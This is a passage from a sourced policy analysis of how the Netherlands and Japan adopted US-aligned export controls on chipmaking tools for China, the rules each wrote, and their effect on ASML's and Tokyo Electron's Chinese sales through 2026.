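No source has confirmed that Washington promised anything in return, and in lithography it had no promise to make, because ASML and Nikon were the firms best placed to take each other's sales of immersion machines. If the Dutch had restricted ASML and Japan had done nothing, Nikon would have been the only seller left for Chinese factories that wanted new immersion machines. Restricting both firms removed that danger, with or without a written clause. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in deposition and etching, and the October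 rules had already shut those firms out of advanced Chinese factories. The protection against losing sales to rivals was incomplete, because South Korea, a small but capable toolmaker, had not joined.

The two governments also obtained secrecy, which addressed a different fear, that of Chinese retaliation. Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened countries that were considering following the American controls (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Because the agreement was sensitive, the three governments did not announce it, Swanson reported, and the White House declined to comment on it to reporters (Durbin and Madhani 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). A month later, Japan's trade ministry had still made no official announcement (Mayer Brown 2023). CSIS considers the silence a real concession,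 because the White House would have liked a signing ceremony but deferred to the allies' wishes.

The Dutch kept up this caution in writing. CSIS noted that Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March 2023 did not mention the United States, Japan or China. In April she described Dutch export policy as "country-neutral", but said that officials consider the destination country when they assess a licence. A rule that formally applies to every country can therefore affect almost only one in practice. She also wrote in the March letter that any additional restrictions should be imposed multilaterally, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023), which would have spread the blame among more governments.

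Silence could delay retaliation but not prevent it, since both countries eventually had to publish their rules. It also left the allies without a published promise to cite if Washington went further, as it did in October 2023, when it applied the zero threshold to machines the Dutch had chosen not to control.

Marc Hijink, a journalist who has written a history of ASML, reports a less well-known Dutch condition: the government insisted that the controls must not worsen the global chip shortage. The shortage began in the pandemic, when carmakers cut their chip orders and then had to wait behind other buyers as demand returned. Most Chinese chip factories make older chips of the kind cars use, so a broad ban on chipmaking tools could have hurt European manufacturers.

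It is unclear whether Washington formally accepted the condition, but it had little reason to refuse, because the American rules already aimed to let China go on making older chips. The Dutch concern outlasted the shortage, which ended in 2023. When the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024, its new trade minister, Reinette Klever, promised to minimise disruption to global trade and value chains.

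### The listing of SMEE

In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive American goods only under licence. The department said SMEE had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. CSIS thought the listing was "likely a helpful step" in winning over the Dutch and Japanese, because it would make light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers harder for SMEE to obtain.

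The reasoning is plausible, because a government that stops its own firm from selling lithography machines will worry about creating a market for a Chinese substitute. But CSIS names no official who linked the two decisions, and the United States listed 35 other Chinese organisations at about the same time. The listing also came within days of Bloomberg's report of an agreement in principle, so it is hard to tell whether it was an inducement or a measure the United States would have taken anyway.

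SMEE was not an urgent threat. In early 2023 CSIS judged it more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese in the chips its machines could produce, and its best model was still a prototype. The controls may also have helped Chinese toolmakers more than the listings hurt them. Rhodium Group found that by late 2024 the combined sales of China's five largest publicly traded makers of front-end chip tools had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 per cent for nine quarters in a row. SMEE is not publicly traded, so that figure excludes it, but it benefits from the same demand for Chinese-made tools.

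### Support for the chip industry at home

Both governments spent heavily on their chip industries in these years, but the dates and recipients of the spending suggest that it was not payment for the controls.

In March 2024 the Dutch cabinet announced Operation Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, technical education and a stronger electricity grid in the Eindhoven region, where ASML has its headquarters. The cabinet wanted to keep ASML from expanding abroad. Wennink had complained that business and parliament differed widely on what was necessary. About 40 per cent of ASML's staff in the Netherlands came from other countries, and parliament was cutting a tax break for such workers as the political mood turned against immigration. The export controls added to the company's frustration, but the package did nothing to replace sales in China and came 14 months after the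 understanding.

Japan's chip subsidies began too early to be a reward for adopting export controls. In June 2022, four months before the American rules, the government approved up to ¥476 billion for a factory in Kumamoto led by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. It gave ¥70 billion that November to Rapidus, a new company meant to make advanced chips in Japan, and a further ¥260 billion in April 2023. In February 2024 it promised up to ¥732 billion for a second Kumamoto plant. The government wanted to rebuild domestic production after decades of decline and the pandemic chip shortage. The subsidies went to chipmakers, not to the toolmakers whose exports the controls restricted.

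The subsidies are indirectly connected to the controls, because new factories have to buy tools. CISTEC told the Commerce Department that "the creation of alternative demand" would be important if controls cut into existing trade. CSIS thought that, with luck, subsidised factories in the United States, Europe and Asia could replace toolmakers' lost Chinese orders in full. Subsidies therefore made the controls easier to bear, but no evidence shows that either government adopted them for that reason.

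### Compensation for lost sales

There is no record that the United States paid either government or its firms for lost sales. Adriaansens had asked for something substantial, and CEPA suggested in January 2023 that Washington could encourage American chipmakers to make up for ASML's lost Chinese business. Neither idea led to a known commitment. The companies would also have had trouble justifying a claim for compensation, since ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued on the day of the Dutch letter, repeated the company's January forecast of no material effect.

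The firms did get time. The Dutch rules took effect seven months after the understanding, and Japan's about six months after. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher presented part of this delay as a help to business, saying that early publication would give companies time to adapt. Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile chipmaking tools. Their imports of these tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to customs figures cited by Allen and Goldston.

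AJOT describes a second secret agreement, a stopgap for 2023, under which ASML would give customers outside China priority for its immersion machines. Demand from those customers was weak, ASML lobbied for licences to sell to China, and the Dutch government granted them. People familiar with the deal said ASML had kept to the letter of the agreement. The extra sales were worth more to ASML than any compensation Washington is known to have discussed, but Washington had not intended them, and the Dutch licensing decisions that allowed them disappointed American officials.

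### Which assurances mattered most

The prospect of an exemption from the direct product rule probably mattered most. An exemption would remove the threat that had most influenced the Dutch, and Washington could withhold it from a government that refused to cooperate. In January 2023, however, the exemption was only an offer, and the zero threshold later that year gave the Dutch good reason to doubt it.

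The two governments also obtained joint restrictions on ASML and Nikon. Each government could accept a smaller Chinese market more easily than the loss of its firm's customers to the other country's firm. This benefit, too, depended on agreement, since neither government would have had much reason to act alone.

The US decision to restrict its own companies first mattered less than Estevez implied. The allies would have had that benefit even if they had refused to join, and their firms could then have profited from it. The decision's value was political, because ministers would have struggled to defend a sacrifice that American companies were not making. Secrecy helped both governments, especially while they were still writing their rules, but it could not last.

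The chip-shortage condition called for something Washington already intended to do. The SMEE listing ranks last among the returns because its link to the talks is a guess and any benefit to ASML or Nikon was years away.

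## The rules each country wrote and the sales they left open

The understanding of January 2023 had no legal force until the two governments wrote it into their own rules. Both governments required licences to export listed machines, avoided naming China, and let officials approve individual sales. The amount of trade the firms lost would depend on which machines each government listed and which sales its officials approved.

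### The Dutch letter of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher told the lower house that the cabinet would require licences for more chipmaking tools. Her letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), set out three aims:

- to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependence in the long term;
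- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

These came from a framework that the cabinet sent to parliament on 1 December 2022, in a letter that also described case-by-case review (Tweede Kamer (2022)). The Dutch had therefore written down their reasoning eight weeks before the understanding, but six months after Washington reportedly asked for a ban on DUV sales.

Officials were to weigh every licence application against all three aims, looking at the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. An official could cite the third aim either to refuse a sale that would help a Chinese rival learn or to approve one that would pay for ASML's research.

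Schreinemacher promised controls on "very specific technologies", including the most advanced DUV immersion machines and deposition tools, and described the choice as surgical. She wrote that talks with "international partners" had also shown that extra controls were necessary. ASML had received no definition of "most advanced", but announced the same day that it took the phrase to mean its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It said its less advanced models served customers making older chips well.

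### The Dutch regulation and its technical line

The Dutch government published the regulation on 30 June 2023 in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, and it took effect on 1 September. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) forbids anyone to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's permission. Moving a machine within the EU does not count as an export.

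Schreinemacher could sign this rule herself, without a vote in parliament. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and a Dutch decree gives that power to the trade minister. She had to notify the European Commission and the other member states, which could copy the Dutch rule, but she didn't need their consent.

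This legal basis fits the first aim better than the other two. CSIS thought the aims of avoiding dependence and keeping the technological lead had to rest on the "public security" wording of Article 9, which is a stretch for a partly economic goal. The ministry wrote mainly about weapons in the regulation's explanatory note and did not mention Dutch technological leadership. It added only that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant implications" for Dutch and allied security in the long run.

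The line between controlled and free DUV machines has two parts. A machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and if its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less. The first condition looks like the one on the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch changed a number in the formula, replacing the factor of 0.35 with 0.25. For the best immersion machines, which have a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result becomes:

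smallest feature = 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The Wassenaar formula gave 50 nanometres for the same machine, which left it uncontrolled. The new factor extends the controls to any 193-nanometre machine with a numerical aperture above about 1.07. Dry machines remain outside the controls because a lens working in air cannot exceed an aperture of 1, so their result can never fall below 48 nanometres.

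The second condition, on overlay, exempts some immersion machines. Overlay measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one already printed on the wafer. It matters most in multiple patterning, because the successive patterns have to line up. Under the 2023 rule, a machine with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres needed a licence and one with an overlay of 1.6 did not, a difference of roughly the width of a silicon atom.

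In practice, the overlay condition covered exactly the machines that ASML had guessed in March would need licences. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the company needed Dutch licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not for its other DUV systems. This is not very surprising, since Schreinemacher had told parliament that her ministry was working closely with business on the rules.

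Besides lithography machines, the 2023 list covered three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles (thin films that keep dust off the photomask) and the equipment for making the pellicles. It also covered software, technology and specially designed parts for all of these.

The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. It estimated that businesses would face a one-off administrative cost of €188,000 to €334,000, plus €20,000 to €54,000 a year. It also noted that the rule affected only a small part of the firms' product range. The cost estimates excluded any sales the firms might lose if officials refused a licence.

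### The Dutch amendments of 2024 and 2025

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended the licence requirement to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) gave firms one day's notice. The ministry said this was meant to spare the industry disadvantage, an explanation that seems odd without knowing who had been licensing these machines.

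The updated Dutch license requirement of 2024 covered ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The US zero threshold of 2023 had already brought these machines under American licensing when they were bound for certain advanced plants. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington, a switch that came sooner because the Dutch rule took effect quickly. ASML called the new requirement a technical change and expected no financial effect.

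Klever, the trade minister, gave a different reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). She said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting these machines. Domino Theory, an online publication, also thought the change mattered more than ASML admitted, partly because the company had reason to play down bad news for investors. The Dutch rule was wider on paper, since it applied to every buyer outside the EU, while the American one applied to a limited number of Chinese plants. But the ministry expected only nine new applications at first and five a year afterwards, so the main change was probably which government decided.

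The next amendment reached well beyond lithography. The government published it on 15 January 2025, to take effect on 1 April, a few weeks after the United States had exempted the Netherlands from the new direct product rule. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) brought the following under licence:

- two types of cleaning tool;
- seven more types of deposition tool, including some for laying down molybdenum and ruthenium;
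- machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers;
- machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres;
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV photomasks;
- upgrades that make a controlled immersion machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour.

In the last change, an EU regulation that took effect on 15 November 2025 added most of the 2023 Dutch list, including the NXT:2000i and its successors, to the EU-wide control list. The Dutch then removed those items from their own list, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) records. The items the Dutch had added in 2024 and 2025, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i, stayed on the national list. The Commission extended the EU list again in September 2026.

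The transfer made the earliest Dutch concession harder to undo. In March 2023 a member of parliament asked Schreinemacher how long the controls would last. She replied in April that they had no end date, but that a minister could always withdraw a ministerial regulation if it was no longer needed (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023)). Since November 2025 a minister has been able to do this only for the later additions, because a Dutch minister cannot remove an item from the EU list alone. The main result of the DUV negotiations therefore became European law, although Schreinemacher had kept the EU out of them in 2022 for fear of losing control.

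### The 23 Japanese tool types

Japan wrote its rules faster than the Netherlands and made them broader. Nishimura, the trade minister, announced a draft on 31 March 2023 and opened it to public comment. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued the final text on 23 May, and the rules took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

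As in the Netherlands, the legal step was small. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act sets the framework, cabinet orders name the categories of goods, and ministerial orders supply the technical details. METI added the 23 tool types by amending one of the ministerial orders.

CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), an outline of the draft by the exporters' body that had asked Washington for an exemption, sorts the types by step in the manufacturing process:

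| Step | Types | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Lay down films of cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum, ruthenium, silicon and insulating materials; coat EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion lithography; coating and developing resist for EUV; EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
| Cleaning | 3 | Remove impurities in a vacuum, before other steps, or after altering the wafer's surface |
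| Etching | 3 | Cut three-dimensional transistor structures; etch with liquid chemicals; cut fine, deep features |
| Annealing | 1 | Remove gaps inside thin films with heat |
| Inspection | 1 | Inspect EUV masks |

Japan's list covered products of Nikon, Tokyo Electron and Screen. The first Dutch list did not include cleaning or etching equipment. In CISTEC's outline, Japan's entry for immersion lithography also had no overlay condition, so Nikon needed licences for machines comparable to the ones ASML could still ship freely.

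Nishimura denied that Japan was aligning its rules with the American ones of October 2022, saying that their content differed. CISTEC's comparison partly supports him. One of the 11 Japanese deposition entries covered more than 95 per cent of the tools on the new American list, and the other ten had no counterpart on that list. But the comparison understates the reach of the American rules, which also restricted unlisted tools bound for advanced Chinese factories.

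CISTEC saw the measure as a first step towards the cooperation among like-minded countries that a METI advisory panel had recommended in June 2021. That date slightly supports the view that Tokyo needed less persuading than The Hague, but the recommendation was general and doesn't show whether Japan would have chosen these 23 tools without an American request.

### Where Japanese firms could still sell easily

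The Japanese controls apply to every destination, but exporters can use simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and territories. According to CISTEC, METI took the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removed Russia and Japan itself, and added Taiwan and Singapore. China has never been a member, so the list left it out without naming it.

Around 160 other countries, including China, fell outside the simpler system. At the press conference of 31 March, a reporter asked Nishimura whether he had China in mind. He answered that "we do not have any particular country in mind", according to the ministry's translation in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) nevertheless described the rules in its headline as drawn up with exports to China in mind.

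Nishimura called the measure "not an export ban but a control" and said officials would permit exports as usual if they found no risk that a tool would serve military purposes. Another reporter said around 30 per cent of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools went to China and asked what would happen to those sales. Nishimura replied that the ministry understood the overall effect on companies to be limited, because the controls covered only very advanced equipment. He based this assessment on what companies had told the ministry and on its plans for licensing, and gave no figures.

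Accounts differ on how cumbersome a sale to China became. METI and Jiji Press say each transaction needed its own licence. *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "specific bulk licence" that covers repeated sales to one established customer. If such licences were available for these tools, Tokyo Electron could have supplied an established Chinese customer with far less paperwork. METI's account deserves more weight because the ministry issues the licences.

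Hogan Lovells also found two limits in the Japanese system. A tool legally exported to one country does not automatically need a new Japanese licence if the buyer later sends it to another, although METI can require the exporter to report such a move. The law also does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry. The United States had controlled both re-exports and the work of its own citizens. Violating the Japanese rules can still bring prison terms of up to ten years and company fines of up to ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

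### Later Japanese extensions

Japan widened its controls on semiconductors and related equipment on 8 September 2024, a day after the Dutch began requiring export licences for ASML's older immersion machines. In November 2025 METI was preparing to add field-programmable logic devices, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. The same revision would also add certain alloy powders and equipment for making peptides, so chip controls were by then part of Japan's routine updates to its control list.

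METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) also describes a rule change for goods not on any control list. Japanese-made machine tools and electronic parts had turned up in Russian weapons. In response, METI decided to require permission for unlisted goods in certain categories, including integrated circuits and inspection equipment, when the exporter learns they will go into conventional weapons or when the buyer gives cause for concern. It can also require a licence, by issuing a notice, for unlisted goods going to 27 trusted countries, including the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, if it suspects that someone will divert them. These powers make suspicious sales easier to stop, but they do not extend the 2023 list to ordinary commercial sales of older tools.

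### Notice periods and the licences of 2023

Until the rules took effect, exporters in both countries could ship every listed tool without one of the new licences. Dutch exporters had 177 days from Schreinemacher's letter and 63 from when the regulation was published. Japanese exporters had 114 days from Nishimura's announcement and 61 from the final text, a period that Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023) called a public awareness period. The delay protected deliveries already under contract and any that Chinese factories could bring forward, and the factories stockpiled.

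ASML then received four more months to ship. It could apply for licences before the regulation took effect on 1 September, so there was no gap in its shipments. That day, it announced that the government had granted the licences it needed to deliver the NXT:2000i and later machines to Chinese customers until the end of 2023. It expected to receive essentially none from 1 January 2024 (TMTPost's *ASML* (2023)). The licences let ASML fulfil existing contracts for its best immersion machines, the products whose sale the January understanding was supposed to stop. Sales were due to end almost ten months after Schreinemacher's letter.

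The government cut this period slightly short. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence covering its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure (DutchNews.nl, *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, 2024). The regulation lets the minister withdraw a licence on grounds of national foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

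ASML reported that the revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers and would have no material effect on its 2023 results. The company had already made most of the sales the licences allowed before the government withdrew part of one. ThePrint (2024) reported that ASML by then expected Chinese customers to account for almost half of its sales in the second half of the year.

DutchNews.nl also relayed a report by the broadcaster NOS that a "formal ban" on exporting these machines to China had begun on 1 January. The regulation contains no ban and no such date. The rule stayed the same, but ASML expected the government to start refusing its applications. The Dutch seem to have moved close to refusal without publishing the change, as Allen and Benson had warned they might.

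### What case-by-case review protected

In the spring of 2023, a member of parliament asked Schreinemacher why she did not draw a clear line and refuse everything beyond it. She answered that the risk of misuse differs between transactions, even within the same country. She denied that each licence would become a matter of international bargaining, and promised that officials would judge every application nationally and on its merits. The partial revocation a few months later is hard to reconcile with that promise if Bloomberg was right about its cause.

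Case-by-case review also protected ASML's sales to its most important customers, a practical reason for it that she did not mention. The Dutch rule covers every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where those customers have their factories. A government that refuses to name China cannot ban exports of a machine without cutting off those customers too. Sales to them were worth far more to ASML than the Chinese sales that officials came to refuse.

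Which sales to China could continue under export review depended on the tool. The best Dutch immersion machines could be sold there only until the end of 2023. Japan's list was longer and included cleaning and deposition tools that factories use in large numbers, so officials had more room to approve sales to plants making ordinary chips. Nishimura said that exports without military risk would go ahead as usual, which suggests that he expected many approvals.

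Foreign-owned factories in China also depended on this discretion. The United States had given them one-year authorisations, but the Dutch regulation has no equivalent, and CISTEC's outline of the Japanese draft does not mention one. Because both systems consider the end user, officials could approve a machine for a South Korean memory plant and refuse the same machine to SMIC. Foreign-owned plants could therefore still be allowed to buy listed tools, but no published rule entitled them to do so.

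### Older machines

The most valuable Dutch exception was probably the one for older machines. Until the Dutch rules were amended in September 2024, ASML needed no Dutch licence to sell or maintain the NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to the trade magazine Computable. From November 2023 the zero threshold brought some of these sales under US control, but this affected "a limited number" of Chinese plants, according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). ASML could still sell to the many factories making older chips.

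Schreinemacher defended the exception in April 2023 as a way to avoid disrupting the supply of mainstream technology. She added that the cabinet would consider more measures if exports of ordinary equipment turned out to harm security.

The exception was weak because the machines it spared could make more than mainstream chips. Domino Theory reported in September 2024 that Chinese chipmakers had been buying up 1970i and 1980i machines and using them, with multiple patterning, to make the country's most advanced chips. The 2023 overlay limit therefore distinguished between ASML's models better than it did between civilian and military use.

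Both countries' lithography controls still exclude dry lithography machines, which protects sales by Canon, ASML and Nikon. The controls on other machines are still disputed. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Servicing

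A lithography machine needs regular calibration, new parts and software updates, so it can eventually become unusable if the seller stops servicing it. The Dutch regulation of 2023 required licences for specially designed parts, for software and for the technology needed to use a controlled machine, although it did not use the word "servicing". Schreinemacher told parliament that Dutch staff always had to be involved in setting up these systems and getting them working, and that this required export licences.

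From September 2023, the Dutch government could stop much of the servicing of the NXT:2000i and its successors by refusing licences for what that work required. It had no such control over the 1970i and 1980i for another year. The delay protected ASML's service income from the machines that Chinese factories had hurried most to buy, and it kept those machines running. When the government brought them under licence in September 2024, it did not mention servicing at first. Later that month it clarified that spare parts and software updates for them now needed licences as well, Domino Theory reported. By then, servicing had become a separate dispute with Washington.

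The January 2025 amendment closed a smaller gap. A factory that cannot buy another immersion machine can still make more chips by upgrading the machines it has. The amendment also required a licence to sell upgrades that raise a machine's hourly output by 1 per cent or more.

Japan's controls extended to programs designed for using the listed tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023). Japanese law also requires approval for transfers of controlled technology. But it left Japanese citizens living abroad free, so an engineer settled in China could keep working in the industry there, whereas an American needed a licence to work at an advanced plant. That exception protected the maintenance of tools already delivered more than the sale of new ones.

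### How the three sets of rules compare

The main US restriction depends on what the buyer's factory makes, while the Dutch and Japanese restrictions depend on which tool is being sold. An American firm needs a licence to sell even an unlisted tool to a Chinese plant that makes 14-nanometre logic chips. A Dutch or Japanese firm can generally sell a similar tool to the same plant without a licence, unless its government has listed the tool or uses its general powers to stop the sale.

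| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed tools, plus unlisted ones for Chinese factories making chips past the US thresholds | Listed tools: the best immersion machines and some deposition tools in 2023; older immersion machines from 2024; cleaning, inspection and more deposition tools from 2025 | Listed tools: 23 types in 2023, including immersion machines; further items from 2024 |
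| Destination | Names China | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler licences for 42 countries and territories |
| Servicing | US persons need a licence to service tools at advanced Chinese factories | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines | Licence for programs and technology for listed tools; no limit on Japanese citizens living abroad |
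| Discretion | Published presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories; case by case for multinationals | Case by case, with no published presumption | Case by case; the minister promised approval where officials see no military risk |

The difference in discretion matters most for judging what the two governments accepted. American toolmakers could tell from the October 2022 rules which sales they were about to lose. The Dutch and Japanese governments gave their firms a list of machines and promised to review each sale, so the size of the loss depended on later decisions that the governments did not have to announce. In January 2023, neither government had to commit to a definite loss, and Washington could not be sure how much it had obtained.

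## What compliance cost in sales and in Chinese retaliation

ASML sold about €6.4 billion of machines to China in 2023, the year the Dutch controls took effect, up from about €2 billion in 2021. It might have sold even more without the controls, so the increase does not prove that they cost ASML nothing. The estimated cost depends on whether one uses what the firms expected to lose, what their accounts show, or what they would have sold without controls.

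### What ASML expected to lose

In January 2023, during the talks, Wennink expected ASML's sales to China to stay at the previous year's level, according to SCMP's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023*. AJOT reported that the company still thought it could make up any shortfall elsewhere.

On 8 March, ASML said it expected no material effect, meaning none large enough to change an investor's view of the company. Its sales came to €27.6 billion that year, so it could have lost several hundred million euros without contradicting that statement. ASML extended the forecast to its longer-term plans because these depended mainly on world demand for chips, not on where the factories would be. That reasoning assumes that if the controls kept a factory from opening in China, ASML would equip one somewhere else.

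By April ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow. BNN Bloomberg reported that China accounted for about 8 per cent of the company's first-quarter sales but about 20 per cent of its backlog, the orders it had accepted and not yet delivered. Bits&Chips' *ASML brushes off chip market headwinds* put the whole backlog at €39 billion, so the Chinese part was about €7.8 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected China's share of sales to move towards 20 per cent as the company filled those orders.

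In January 2024, ASML expected the controls to cut its potential sales to China that year by 10 to 15 per cent. Sterling's *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales by 10-15%* reports that the estimate covered both the end of Dutch licences for the best immersion machines and the American limits on older ones, so the Dutch controls alone cost less.

ASML's forecasts for China kept turning out too low. Its Chinese sales roughly tripled in 2023, when it had expected them to hold steady. In July 2025 it expected China to supply about 25 per cent of that year's sales, but the share was 33 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). ASML had some reason to sound cautious, since high Chinese sales invited new restrictions. In October 2025 a US House committee cited those sales as a sign that toolmakers had profited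 despite the controls.

### What ASML's accounts show

ASML's quarterly presentations give China's share of system sales, which cover only new machines. Its annual reports give China's share of total net sales, which also include servicing, spare parts and upgrades. China's share of total sales has been lower each year because other countries buy proportionally more servicing and upgrades.

China's share fell by 7 or 8 percentage points in 2025, whether measured by total sales or by system sales. News reports often mix the two measures. Caixin Global lists 29 per cent for 2023, 36 per cent for 2024 and 33 per cent for 2025, but the 2024 figure is a share of total sales and the others are shares of system sales. This makes the 2025 decline look like only 3 points.

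| Period | China's share of system sales | China's share of total net sales |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% | |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | |
| 2023 | 29% (€6.4 billion) | 26.3% (€7.3 billion) |
| First quarter of 2024 | 49% (about €2 billion) | |
| 2024 | 41% (€8.9 billion) | 36.1% (€10.2 billion) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | |
| 2025 | 33% (€8.1 billion) | 29.1% (€9.5 billion) |
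| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% (probably system sales) | |

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives the shares of total sales for 2024 and 2025, and TechPowerUp quotes the 2023 share from an earlier annual report. Most of the euro amounts are a year's share multiplied by that year's total sales.

China's share of ASML's sales rose to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts this at about €2.7 billion, which is 23 per cent of total sales of €11.66 billion. If the share covers only new machines, as in ASML's earlier quarterly figures, the right amount is about €1.9 billion, because €3.3 billion of the total came from servicing and upgrades.

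China's share of ASML's sales can also mislead because it depends on how much other customers buy. The record 49 per cent in early 2024 came in a weak quarter, when ASML's total sales fell to €5.29 billion from €7.24 billion three months before (SCMP, *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up*). Even so, Chinese customers spent about as much on machines in that quarter as in all of 2021.

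### Why sales to China rose after the controls

Fear of the controls was one cause of the rise in Dutch exports to China. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a "buying spree" before the controls took effect. He thought ASML's machines, which cost tens of millions of euros each, were driving the total. The notice periods and the last licences of 2023 gave Chinese factories time to stockpile.

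The backlog of old orders was probably a larger cause in 2023. According to Computable, Wennink said in July 2023 that for two years ASML had been able to ship well under half of the machines its Chinese customers wanted. Chipmakers elsewhere then grew more cautious and put off deliveries, partly because new factories in Taiwan and the United States were short of construction workers. ASML sent those machines to China instead. In the spring it had €7.8 billion of Chinese orders waiting, more than it delivered to China that whole year, so the backlog alone could account for the rise.

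The two causes overlap, however. If a Chinese factory ordered more machines than it needed in 2021 or 2022 because it feared that Washington would eventually cut it off, ASML would still record an old order and might not know why the factory had placed it.

Neither cause explains why Chinese sales stayed high after the NXT:2000i and later machines were no longer available. China's share of ASML's sales reached its record in the first quarter of 2024, when ASML expected no Dutch licences for those machines, so Chinese factories must have been buying older ones. Wennink had noticed in January 2023 that the American rules were first pushing Chinese chipmakers to invest in slightly less advanced capacity. The controls thus shifted some Chinese demand to machines ASML could still sell. In 2025, ASML's sales of DUV machines in China were still stronger than it had expected, according to its *Financial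 performance*, while demand for ordinary chips elsewhere remained weak.

### The Japanese firms

Tokyo Electron's sales to China also surged. According to the company's accounts, China made up about 44 per cent of its sales in the year to March 2024, or roughly ¥800 billion of ¥1.83 trillion, up from about 26 per cent two years earlier. The Japanese controls were in force for eight months of that year. The company's total sales fell that year, and would have fallen much further without its Chinese customers.

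Screen's Chinese sales of chipmaking equipment also rose after the rules took effect. Nikon's accounts are less informative because the division that sells its chip lithography machines also sells machines for making displays, and China is a large market for those. Japanese trade figures avoid that problem. China's share of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools rose from the roughly 30 per cent mentioned at Nishimura's press conference to about half by early 2024.

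Old orders explain less of the Japanese rise, because factories making ordinary chips need Tokyo Electron's and Screen's tools in large numbers. Nishimura correctly predicted a limited effect on Japanese companies, and if anything overestimated the harm.

### How demand for AI chips replaced Chinese sales

ASML's sales to China, including servicing, did not begin to fall until 2025, when they dropped by about €0.7 billion. Other customers were buying far more by then. Sales to Taiwan, home of TSMC, rose by about €4 billion that year, from 15.4 to 25.5 per cent of a larger total. ASML attributed the growth mainly to AI, which was leading chipmakers to add capacity for the most advanced logic and memory chips.

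The same thing happened faster in early 2026. China's share of sales dropped from 36 to 19 per cent in one quarter, while South Korea's doubled to 45 per cent and Taiwan's rose from 13 to 23 per cent (Caixin Global's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026)). The end of the backlog explains the timing better than the export controls cited in the headline, which had changed little since the previous quarter. Dassen had already predicted in October 2025 that sales to China would return to "more reasonable business" after a very high cycle, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

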